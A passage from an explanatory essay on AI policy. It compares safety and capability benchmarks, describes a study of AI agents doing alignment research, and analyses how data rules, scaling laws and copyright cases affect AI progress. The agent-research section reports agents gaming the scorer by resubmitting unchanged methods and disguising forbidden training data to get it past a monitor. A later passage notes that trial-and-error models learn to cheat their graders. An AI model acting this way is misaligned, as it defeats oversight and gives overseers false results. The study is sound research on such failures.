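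Later studies also found that many safety benchmarks are correlated with capability, but they make it harder to treat safety as a single quantity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others of their own kind, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, often the only bias figure that companies report for a new model, behaved more like a reasoning test. The clearest exceptions were the benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

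*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three factors together explained 77%. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to whatever the TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer benchmarks have in common.

For AI agents, the relation between safety and capability depends on which kind of safety is measured. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. This measure had a correlation of +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). When they added more models, the last two figures moved to −0.16 and +0.34, though the changes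 were within the margin of error. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested 18. Ren and colleagues' figures come from 26 models, so the extreme ones are probably reliable and the middling ones less so.

### AI agents as safety researchers

All these studies ask whether a more capable model is also a safer one. A more capable model might also be better at safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study released in August. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the failure in a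 small open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

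(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would thus get 0.5. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. The monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used benchmark data. The scoring program disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

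For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a fair contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

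The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. Some disguised forbidden training data to get it past the monitor. None of the winning methods Chen and colleagues reported came from an attempt they had flagged.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours choosing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples.

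If these results hold up, capabilities research produces AI agents that can do safety research cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study's human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A rule that kept companies from building better models would also keep safety teams from using them. The study is fairly good evidence against Vaughan's assumption that slowing capabilities research would leave safety research unaffected.

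But the agents can only improve what somebody can score. The same loop of proposing, training and scoring would work on capability benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and others have no benchmark yet. The check on general abilities excluded methods that made a model less capable but would have kept any that made it more capable, so the study doesn't show that the agents' methods were purely safety methods.

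*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility. Much of alignment research consists of tasks whose results are hard to check. Even AI agents that aren't trying to sabotage the research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A company would then train its next model, confident that the model was aligned. In that case, capability gains would speed up the part of safety research that people can already measure and add false confidence about the rest.

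### Three tests for telling the work apart

An exemption for safety research would need a test of what qualifies, and there are at least three candidates. The simplest is the researchers' intent. This test requires no measurement, but people can easily claim good intentions and have reasons to. Ren and colleagues observe that work by well-known safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default, that companies like to present capability gains as responsible development, and that applicants describe projects in whatever terms appeal to funders.

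An inspector could instead measure whether a project's results correlate with general capability. This test is harder to fake, but its outcome depends on the benchmark, as the two calibration formulas show. The test would also exclude work on a real danger that shrinks as models improve.

The remaining test is who benefits from the research. If the gains go mostly to the developer and its customers, the market will pay for the work and it hardly needs an exemption. The case for an exemption is stronger when the work mainly protects other people, such as the possible victims of a biological weapon. In practice, the work often benefits both groups. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help with such a weapon also protects its developer's reputation.

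These tests give different results for RLHF. Christiano intended it as safety research. The measured correlations mostly classify it as capabilities research, because MT-Bench and the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, which measure roughly what RLHF trains for, correlate with the capabilities score at 78.7% and 62.1%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which developers also train with human feedback, correlates negatively. In 2017 RLHF mainly benefited alignment researchers who wanted something to build on, but by the end of 2022 it benefited OpenAI and the users of ChatGPT. An inspector who judged by intent would have approved Christiano's project and might have stopped a product team from running much the same procedure five years later, when the method was already public.

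## How limits on training data would slow AI

A regulator can enforce a rule on training data without sorting research into safety and capabilities work. It only has to know what text, images or recordings a developer copied and whether the owners agreed. Artists, publishers and privacy advocates want such rules for their own reasons. In 2022 and 2023, some people worried about AI risk proposed them in online discussions as a way to slow AI progress.

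### Licences, refusals, deletions and a cartel

Compulsory licensing would require developers to buy permission for the copyrighted works they train on. One suggestion was to pay for artists to sue OpenAI over its image generator DALL-E 2, as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for lawsuits against the website Gawker. If the artists won, developers would lose time finding owners and negotiating with them, and would have to do without works whose owners refused or never answered. In copyright law, however, a compulsory licence usually means that the owner must accept a set fee, in which case developers would spend money but little time. Critics doubted that American courts would require licences, because training arguably transforms a work into something new, which counts in favour of fair use. They also expected licensing to favour giant companies, which can afford the fees, and countries that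 don't enforce copyright.

A legal right to refuse scraping, the automated copying of web pages, would require developers to check before training whether each page's author had refused, and to remove pages whose authors refused later. Supporters thought this would be costly even if few people used the right. That seems doubtful if people can register a refusal in a form that software reads, because a scraper can then skip the page automatically. But finding copies of the same text on other people's sites is harder.

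European privacy law already lets people ask what personal data a company holds about them and, in many cases, demand its deletion. The proposal was that Europeans should make such requests if a model has learned their names. Removing a person from a trained model is much harder than finding and deleting their records in a stored data set, because what the model learned about them is spread across parameters that also encode everything else. The only sure method is to retrain the model without their data. The delay therefore depends on what the regulator accepts. Retraining after every batch of requests could take months, while a filter that keeps the model from mentioning a person would take almost no effort.

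The most ambitious proposal was a data cartel modelled on OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Owners of data would bargain together, backed by a law that would let people sue over even a remote connection between their writing and a model's output. Developers would have to pay the cartel's price or train on less data.

But a developer can keep using a book it has copied, whereas oil has to be replaced once it is burned. A few governments controlled the oil, while millions of people own the text, and many of them would sell for less than the cartel asked. The proposal also depended on developers taking a long time to find methods that need less data. They would keep those methods if the cartel collapsed, so they could then make up some of the lost time.

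An early objection to all these rules, and still a good one, was that they might change which kind of AI developers build. A model that learns by predicting text needs an enormous amount of other people's writing, while an agent that learns by trial and error needs much less. Some people thought the agent was also more dangerous.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

How much a data rule slows development depends on how much worse a model gets with less data, and on what it costs to make up the difference. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models to find out. The largest had over 16 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 5 to 500 billion tokens. A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. They fitted this formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model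 they built with it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, or prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity).
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- A and B set the size of the penalties for having a finite model and finite data.
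- a and b set how quickly those penalties shrink as the model and the data grow.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The formula assumes that the model trains on each token only once.

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367

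Suppose a rule removes half the data. The data penalty rises from 0.1632 to 0.1981. To reach the same loss as before, the developer must cut the model penalty from 0.0835 to about 0.0485, which takes 4.9 times as many parameters, or about 345 billion. The larger model trains on half as many tokens, so compute rises by a factor of about 2.5.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Google DeepMind commissioned the report. At fivefold growth, a developer waits about seven months for 2.5 times the compute. Under the formula, a model trained on a quarter of the data needs about 2,200 times as many parameters. With less than about 23% of the data, no model is large enough, because the data penalty alone exceeds the two original penalties combined.

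### The disputed fit

The published constants behind these figures are wrong, so the figures are not reliable evidence that limiting data would have a large effect. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the position and colour of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. Fitting the same formula to these points gave them clearly different constants. The original paper had rounded its constants too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. One of its lead authors confirmed the early stopping.

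The published fit also implies that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods in the original paper. The advice to use about 20 has held up better than the fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as compute grows, provided the exponents a and b are nearly equal.

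The correction matters a lot for a data rule. The table shows the calculation repeated for Chinchilla with each set of constants, again assuming that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Constants | Parameters, half the data | Compute | Delay | Parameters, a quarter of the data | Compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 4.9× | 2.5× | 7 months | 2,200× | 550× | 47 months |
| Published, before rounding | 3.8× | 1.9× | 5 months | 130× | 33× | 26 months |
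| Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.4× | 1.2× | 1.5 months | 15× | 3.7× | 10 months |

Rounding two exponents thus accounts for much of the difference. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to another collection of web text, with results close to the corrected ones. It gives 2.5 times the parameters for half the data and 16 times for a quarter. The low estimates are therefore more believable, and they make halving the data a fairly minor obstacle to training. The larger model would also cost more to run, roughly in proportion to its parameters, so the developer would pay about 2.4 times as much for every answer it sold.

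Even the corrected formula is a poor guide to the effects of severe restrictions. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the loss it predicts rises without limit as the data runs out, whereas a model that has learned nothing still has a finite loss. The formula also can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and predicts other text less well, and it counts a token the model sees twice as two different tokens.

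Training practice has changed too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer that expects millions of customers would rather train a smaller model for longer, because smaller models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as using up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

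Such models depend less on data, even though they use more of it. By the corrected formula, the developer of a model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens could halve the data and reach the same loss with a model only 16% larger, using less training compute. The exact figure is unreliable because this stretches the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to. Still, it is clear enough that after so much text, another trillion tokens would lower the loss very little.

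### A one-off cut and a lasting cap

These calculations all assume a single cut, which delays every later model by about the same amount if the data supply then resumes its growth. Under a cap that keeps data sets at a fixed size, the delay grows over time. Suppose the developer in the Chinchilla example may never use more than 1.4 trillion tokens and puts all its new compute into larger models, while an unrestricted rival divides the growth evenly between model and data. By the corrected formula, the capped developer takes 12 months to reach the level its rival reaches in about 11. After two years it is where the rival was at 18 months, and after three years it is where the rival was at 23. It never gets past the level the rival reaches after about 31 months, however large its models become.

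So a lasting cap looks much stronger than a one-off cut, and it has little effect at first, which might make it easier to pass. But this comparison assumes that developers can train only on fresh human text.

### When the public text runs out

Developers already face something like a cap on training data, because the supply of new text grows much more slowly than data centres do. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

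The best-known forecast of when AI developers will run out of training text is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of text, or about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They guessed that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10 to 40% of web text without making their models noticeably worse, and that training on the same text several times can stretch it up to fivefold. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and data sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. They concluded that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

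Epoch AI's 2025 report gives a similar answer with faster growth, 2.7-fold a year. It estimates the stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, all of which developers could use before 2030, especially if they keep giving small models long training runs. Adding images, audio and video might increase the supply tenfold or more, but only if models learn as much from them as from text, which they didn't at the time. An earlier Epoch AI report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated the total from all these sources at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a fifty-fold range.

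If data sets grow 2.7-fold a year, a rule that removed half the stock of training data would make developers run out only about eight months sooner. Removing 90% would make them run out a little over two years sooner. Until then, they could in principle train on what remained. Leading models in early 2025 seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), so half the stock would have been more than enough.

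However, refusals aren't random. A newspaper or a publisher of medical textbooks is much more likely to refuse, or to charge, than someone who commented on a video years ago. A rule that removed 5% of the tokens could therefore remove a much larger share of the text that developers most want.

Data scarcity had some effect even without such a rule. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that limited web text slowed progress in 2025. But new techniques, especially reinforcement learning, kept up the overall pace. This is about the closest thing to a natural experiment on limiting training data, although nobody can observe how fast progress would have been with more text.

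### Training on the same text again

The easiest response to a shortage is to train on the same data several times, with each pass called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises their result: about four epochs do almost no harm compared with fresh text, further passes help up to about 16, and the gains end at around 40. Taken at face value, this means a developer could lose three quarters of its text, train on the rest four times and get a model that is almost as good.

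More recent work is less optimistic about repeating data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that four epochs is the right number only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. The recommended number is lower for frontier models, because it falls as models grow and as developers use more tokens per parameter. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) finds that repetition beyond some point makes the model worse, and that developers should spend the compute on a larger model instead.

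Better training methods recover part of what is lost by repeating data. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and tested how good a model they could train with unlimited compute. With the usual recipe, models soon overfitted when they had too many epochs or too many parameters, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They then increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept getting better, which let the researchers estimate that an infinitely large one would reach a loss of 3.43. Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With enough models of 300 million parameters, the estimated limit fell to 3.34, and to 3.27 after further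 tuning. They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match larger models combined with averaging.

A developer can avoid running eight models for every customer by training a single small model to imitate their average. When Kim and colleagues did this, the small model kept 83% of the improvement. They also continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default method did with all 73 billion.

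If the factor of five held for frontier models, it would offset the loss of about 80% of their training data. But it comes from a training set tens of thousands of times smaller than theirs and assumes almost unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues predict that the advantage persists with more data. Lovelace and colleagues find that strong weight decay reduces their measure of overfitting by about 70%, which supports part of the explanation. Nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model.

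Data prices push developers in the same direction as bans. Bryant calculates how a developer should divide its budget when data costs money, and finds that as the price rises, the developer should use a smaller data set and train for more epochs. A licensing fee would therefore slow developers less than its size suggests, because they would buy less text and train on it more times.

### Text written by models

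Developers can also have an existing model write the training data. They might ask it to rewrite good articles in other styles or to work through textbook exercises, and then filter the results. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. A year at that rate yields 36 trillion tokens, more than twice what leading models seemed to be trained on in early 2025.

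The main difficulty with synthetic data is getting new information, rather than enough text. A model can only write what it has in some sense already learned, so plain rewriting adds little. Forethought reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human text. This weakness would matter most with new ideas. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs in which people used it. The next model would not learn a new design nearly as well from a handful of machine-written papers.

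Synthetic data weakens a limit on human-written text but does not remove it. It also creates a loophole, because a model trained on a restricted book can generate a lot of unrestricted text about the same subject.

### Data that people sell or hand over

A consent rule hardly affects data that people produce specifically for a developer. Forethought describes a shift from low-paid crowd workers to specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, now looks for people with credentials in their field. Other firms turn complex real software into training exercises.

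Developers could not replace the web by commissioning new text. At an assumed price of 10 cents a word, the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla would cost about $112 billion, and people would have to write them all. But 50 million tokens of expert work would cost $4 million at the same price, a small expense for a frontier developer. A licensing law might lead developers to commission more work, since it would make existing text more expensive relative to new text.

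However, expert data helps only until a model is as good as the best specialists. After that, the model can no longer learn from their demonstrations, and the developer has to create better examples than any human could. Forethought expects this to slow progress. The slowdown would affect every developer, with or without a data rule.

User data is potentially a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, and much of what people write online is on social media and other platforms. A company that owns such a platform, or a popular chatbot, can use its terms of service to ask users for permission to train on their data. A strict consent rule could therefore stop a new firm with no users while barely affecting a company with a billion.

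Business data is harder to get. Companies often regard their internal records as their main advantage over competitors, and sellers of AI services currently win customers by promising never to train on them. Forethought expects this to change as the data becomes more valuable. An AI developer might pay for the data with its own shares, or train a separate version of its model that only the customer can use. Forethought also calculates that for a given job, 1,000 people who recorded their screens for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Employees may well object to making recordings that could train AI to replace them, and the law could support them, so this seems to be one of the few sources of data that a rule could still cut off before developers have it.

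### Tasks with answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has done more than anything else to reduce how much limits on training data could slow AI. The developer gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a piece of software with a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. People supply the problems, but the developer uses compute to generate nearly all the text.

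Epoch AI cites an estimate that training DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model trained in this way, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made material into trillions of generated tokens, on the order of 100,000 for every human one. Halving the human-made material would remove a few million words of exercises.

The early objection anticipated this shift. Developers who are short of text have a reason to put more effort into systems that learn by trial and error, and those systems learn whatever earns a high score, including ways to cheat the program that scores them. Scarce text was only one reason for the shift, and developers would probably have made it anyway, but limits on training data would push them further toward it.

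Reinforcement learning still depends on human data. Models usually start with pretraining on human text, because a model that knew nothing would almost never stumble on a correct answer. Developers also need human data for the many tasks that lack a program to mark answers reliably. According to Forethought, skills learned by reinforcement learning still carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent. If that continues, developers that want to automate AI research may have to collect data on most parts of a researcher's work, including how researchers judge which experiments are worth running, which they seldom write down.

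Forethought thinks that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but it expects data shortages to matter less afterwards. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so the search for better algorithms doesn't need a growing supply. Forethought would be surprised if data problems even doubled the length of a period in which AI systems rapidly improved their own software. If this is right, limits on data could slow progress mainly before AI systems take over the research, and restricting records of skilled work would do more than restricting old web pages.

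### What a rule would have to cover

A law against scraping without consent would now cover only one of a frontier developer's data sources. Caputo describes a similar problem with laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute. Legislators wrote them when larger pretraining runs were the main way to improve models, and the laws become less effective as developers turn to other methods. He suggests monitoring several inputs, including data and the compute used to run finished models.

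To constrain a frontier developer, a data rule would have to cover the copies the company already holds as well as new scraping. Regulators would have to limit how often and how intensively a company may reuse permitted text, or accept that better methods will get several times as much training value from it. The rule would also have to restrict synthetic data in the same way as the text used to train the model that generated it. Otherwise a company could train one model on all available text, have it generate a large new body of text, and train the next model on that.

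Rules that require consent would not restrict data that people willingly sell or donate. A regulator could not use them to stop a banker from selling spreadsheets to OpenAI, for example. Only a limit on the total amount of training data, whatever its source, would do that, and it would have to count automatically marked exercises too. Such a limit would restrict training directly rather than protect anyone's property or privacy, so it would lose the support of the artists and publishers who made limits on data politically attractive.

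To enforce the limits, inspectors would need access to records of where every data set came from, since outsiders usually can't tell from a finished model what data it was trained on. The limits would have to apply both to models trained in a country and to models sold there, or companies could train abroad.

Models already trained are the hardest case. If the law exempts them, their owners keep the benefit of having trained on the unrestricted web and can use the old models to write data, to judge answers, or as the starting point for new ones. A newcomer would have to begin with whatever data it could license. If the law covers them, developers must withdraw the models or train replacements on permitted data, and millions of customers would lose a product they use every day. A legislature could compromise, for example by allowing companies to keep selling an old model but forbidding its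 use in training another. That would close the most valuable loophole at the large companies, but it could not do much about open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep training it.

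## What copyright, consent and privacy law have cost AI developers

Developers have so far faced much narrower rules than these. Legislatures wrote most copyright and privacy laws before large language models existed, so judges and regulators have had to work out how they apply to training. Four years of lawsuits have cost some developers enormous sums, but it is hard to find a frontier model that came out late or noticeably worse because of these laws, as we would expect if they were slowing AI down.

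### Fair use in American courts

American copyright law allows copying without permission if the use is "fair". Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair. As of November 2026, only trial judges had applied this test to models that generate text.

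In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books used to train Anthropic's Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He also approved of Anthropic buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. But *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company had downloaded at least seven million more from pirate sites, and Alsup refused to excuse the permanent library it built from them. Lee called the ruling a blueprint for AI companies, which seems right, because a developer can buy one second-hand copy of a book, scan it and train on it without asking the author. The plaintiffs won on the pirated copies, but they did not win a consent requirement, which is the only thing that would have limited the supply of data.

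Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case about its Llama models, but warned that AI-written books could flood the market and harm the authors whose work the model was trained on. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that this "market dilution" could defeat a fair-use defence in a case with better evidence. The theory matters to anyone who hopes copyright will slow AI, because a developer can't avoid this claim by buying the books.

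The writers suing Meta in *Kadrey* must wait to appeal (Weld 2026, *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'*). In the meantime, they are pursuing a narrower claim that Meta shared pieces of pirated books with others while downloading them through the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, so ROSS trained its AI on about 25,000 memos that a contractor had based on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that editors add to court opinions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use.

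According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court found that ROSS used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw and could have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free. It also found that the copying threatened Westlaw's subscriptions and a growing market for training data. Only the largely factual nature of the headnotes favoured ROSS. On 2 December the court declined to rehear the case, according to Moreno's *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (2026).

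ROSS's engine could only find existing passages, and the court said that models which write new text raise a different question. Its view of licensing could still affect them. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count licence fees lost to unlicensed training as harm. Chhabria did so because the argument is circular, since a publisher has lost a fee only if the developer was obliged to pay it, which is what a court has to decide. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that the Third Circuit counted such fees without discussing the circularity. The law firm suggests that judges may ask first whether the training is transformative and consider lost fees only if it isn't.

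The case with the most at stake, which the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, is still undecided. A federal court in Manhattan is hearing it together with 11 other suits. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a fair-use ruling in November. Under American law, owners who claim a fixed sum instead of proving their losses are normally owed at least $750 per infringed work. If all 10.8 million works qualified for separate awards, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe at least $8.1 billion. The actual figure would probably be lower, because the judge has already narrowed the claims and could count many articles as a single work.

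In its original complaint, the Times also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. That would slow OpenAI far more than a fine, but the judge would first have to reject the fair-use defence and then choose to take a product away from a very large number of people.

Publishers have gained another way to sue. On 4 December a federal appeals court in New York revived a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accuse OpenAI of removing copyright information, such as authors' names, from their articles. The court agreed that this amounts to traditional infringement (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). Developers could avoid this claim in future by leaving that information in.

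### What $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic must pay the copyright owners of about 482,000 books roughly $3,000 per book before fees and destroy the pirated files. The owners gave up claims over past copying of those books but can still sue over future copying or over what Claude writes.

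The payment per book is four times the usual statutory minimum and 2% of the $150,000 maximum for deliberate infringement. Damages at trial could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, so Anthropic had good reason to settle a case it had partly won. Lawful copies would have been far cheaper. Assuming it costs $20 to buy and scan a used book, the same 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. Because the settlement was for piracy, it is a poor guide to what other developers would pay for training data.

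The settlement was a large sum for Anthropic, equal to between three and four months of sales at the annual rate of more than $5 billion that the company announced in September 2025. But it was small compared with the cost of computing. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centres, about 33 times as much.

There is no sign that the case delayed a model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, four days after the judge preliminarily approved the settlement. The company told the court that it had not used the pirated data sets to train any commercially released language model, so it could destroy the files without retraining anything. *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the company as training on the pirated books, but both accounts can be true if it used them only for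 models it never released commercially.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in the same month that it announced $13 billion in new investment, so it hardly had to choose between paying them and buying chips to train models. A smaller company, or one whose investors had lost interest, might have had to make that choice.

### Opting out in Europe

European Union law gives copyright owners a clearer right to refuse. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine even reserved works.

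Since August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has required providers of new general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data. According to the Act's preamble, the policy requirement applies wherever the training takes place, so a company selling in the EU could not avoid the opt-out by training elsewhere. The summary describes the data only in broad terms, and an author may still be unable to tell whether a company used a particular book.

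German courts have ruled on what the copyright exception for data mining covers. In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a data set for image generators. He lost in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. In Munich, OpenAI lost a case in November 2025 to GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, which made the model a copy, and that the exception did not cover copies of that kind.

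A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken nearly the opposite view in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over an image generator. The judge held that a model that does not store pictures is not an infringing copy of them. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The Munich court's reasoning matters more for the pace of AI. If a model is itself a copy, its owner needs the copyright holders' permission to offer it in Germany, wherever it was trained, so copyright law also applies to models already in use. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as popular lyrics. A developer could therefore comply by licensing or removing a small part of that data, which would probably be little more than a nuisance.

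Courts in Canada and India are also making it harder for developers to avoid a data rule by training abroad. Canada's largest news organisations can sue OpenAI in Ontario, although OpenAI argued that most of the alleged copying happened elsewhere, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). The Delhi High Court held in July 2026 that Indian copyright law applied to OpenAI because the company had accessed a news agency's articles from within India. In the same interim order, it found that the training was probably lawful. OpenAI has appealed against the finding that Indian law applies, according to Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India's Copyright Law* (2026).

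### How much of the web has closed

Many website owners have tried to block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that scrape websites, rather than wait for court rulings. They usually use robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site, but a crawler can ignore the file.

The main audit of these refusals is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. They examined about 14,000 sites from three widely used collections of web text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Roughly 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. They used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

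By April 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted crawling of at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Most of these restrictions were added in the previous year. The robots.txt share is higher among the important sources because large, well-run sites are the most likely to restrict crawling. The terms of service figure is higher than the robots.txt figure for C4 as a whole because many sites forbid copying in their terms but not in robots.txt.

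*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to almost 60% in May 2025. Only about 9% of misinformation sites did. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service.

The effect on models seems small so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Excluding those sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding the major biomedical publishers made models worse in that field. These models are tiny by current standards, and a frontier model may depend more on rare specialist text. But the finding on general knowledge fits the corrected scaling law, under which losing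 a few percent of the tokens has little effect.

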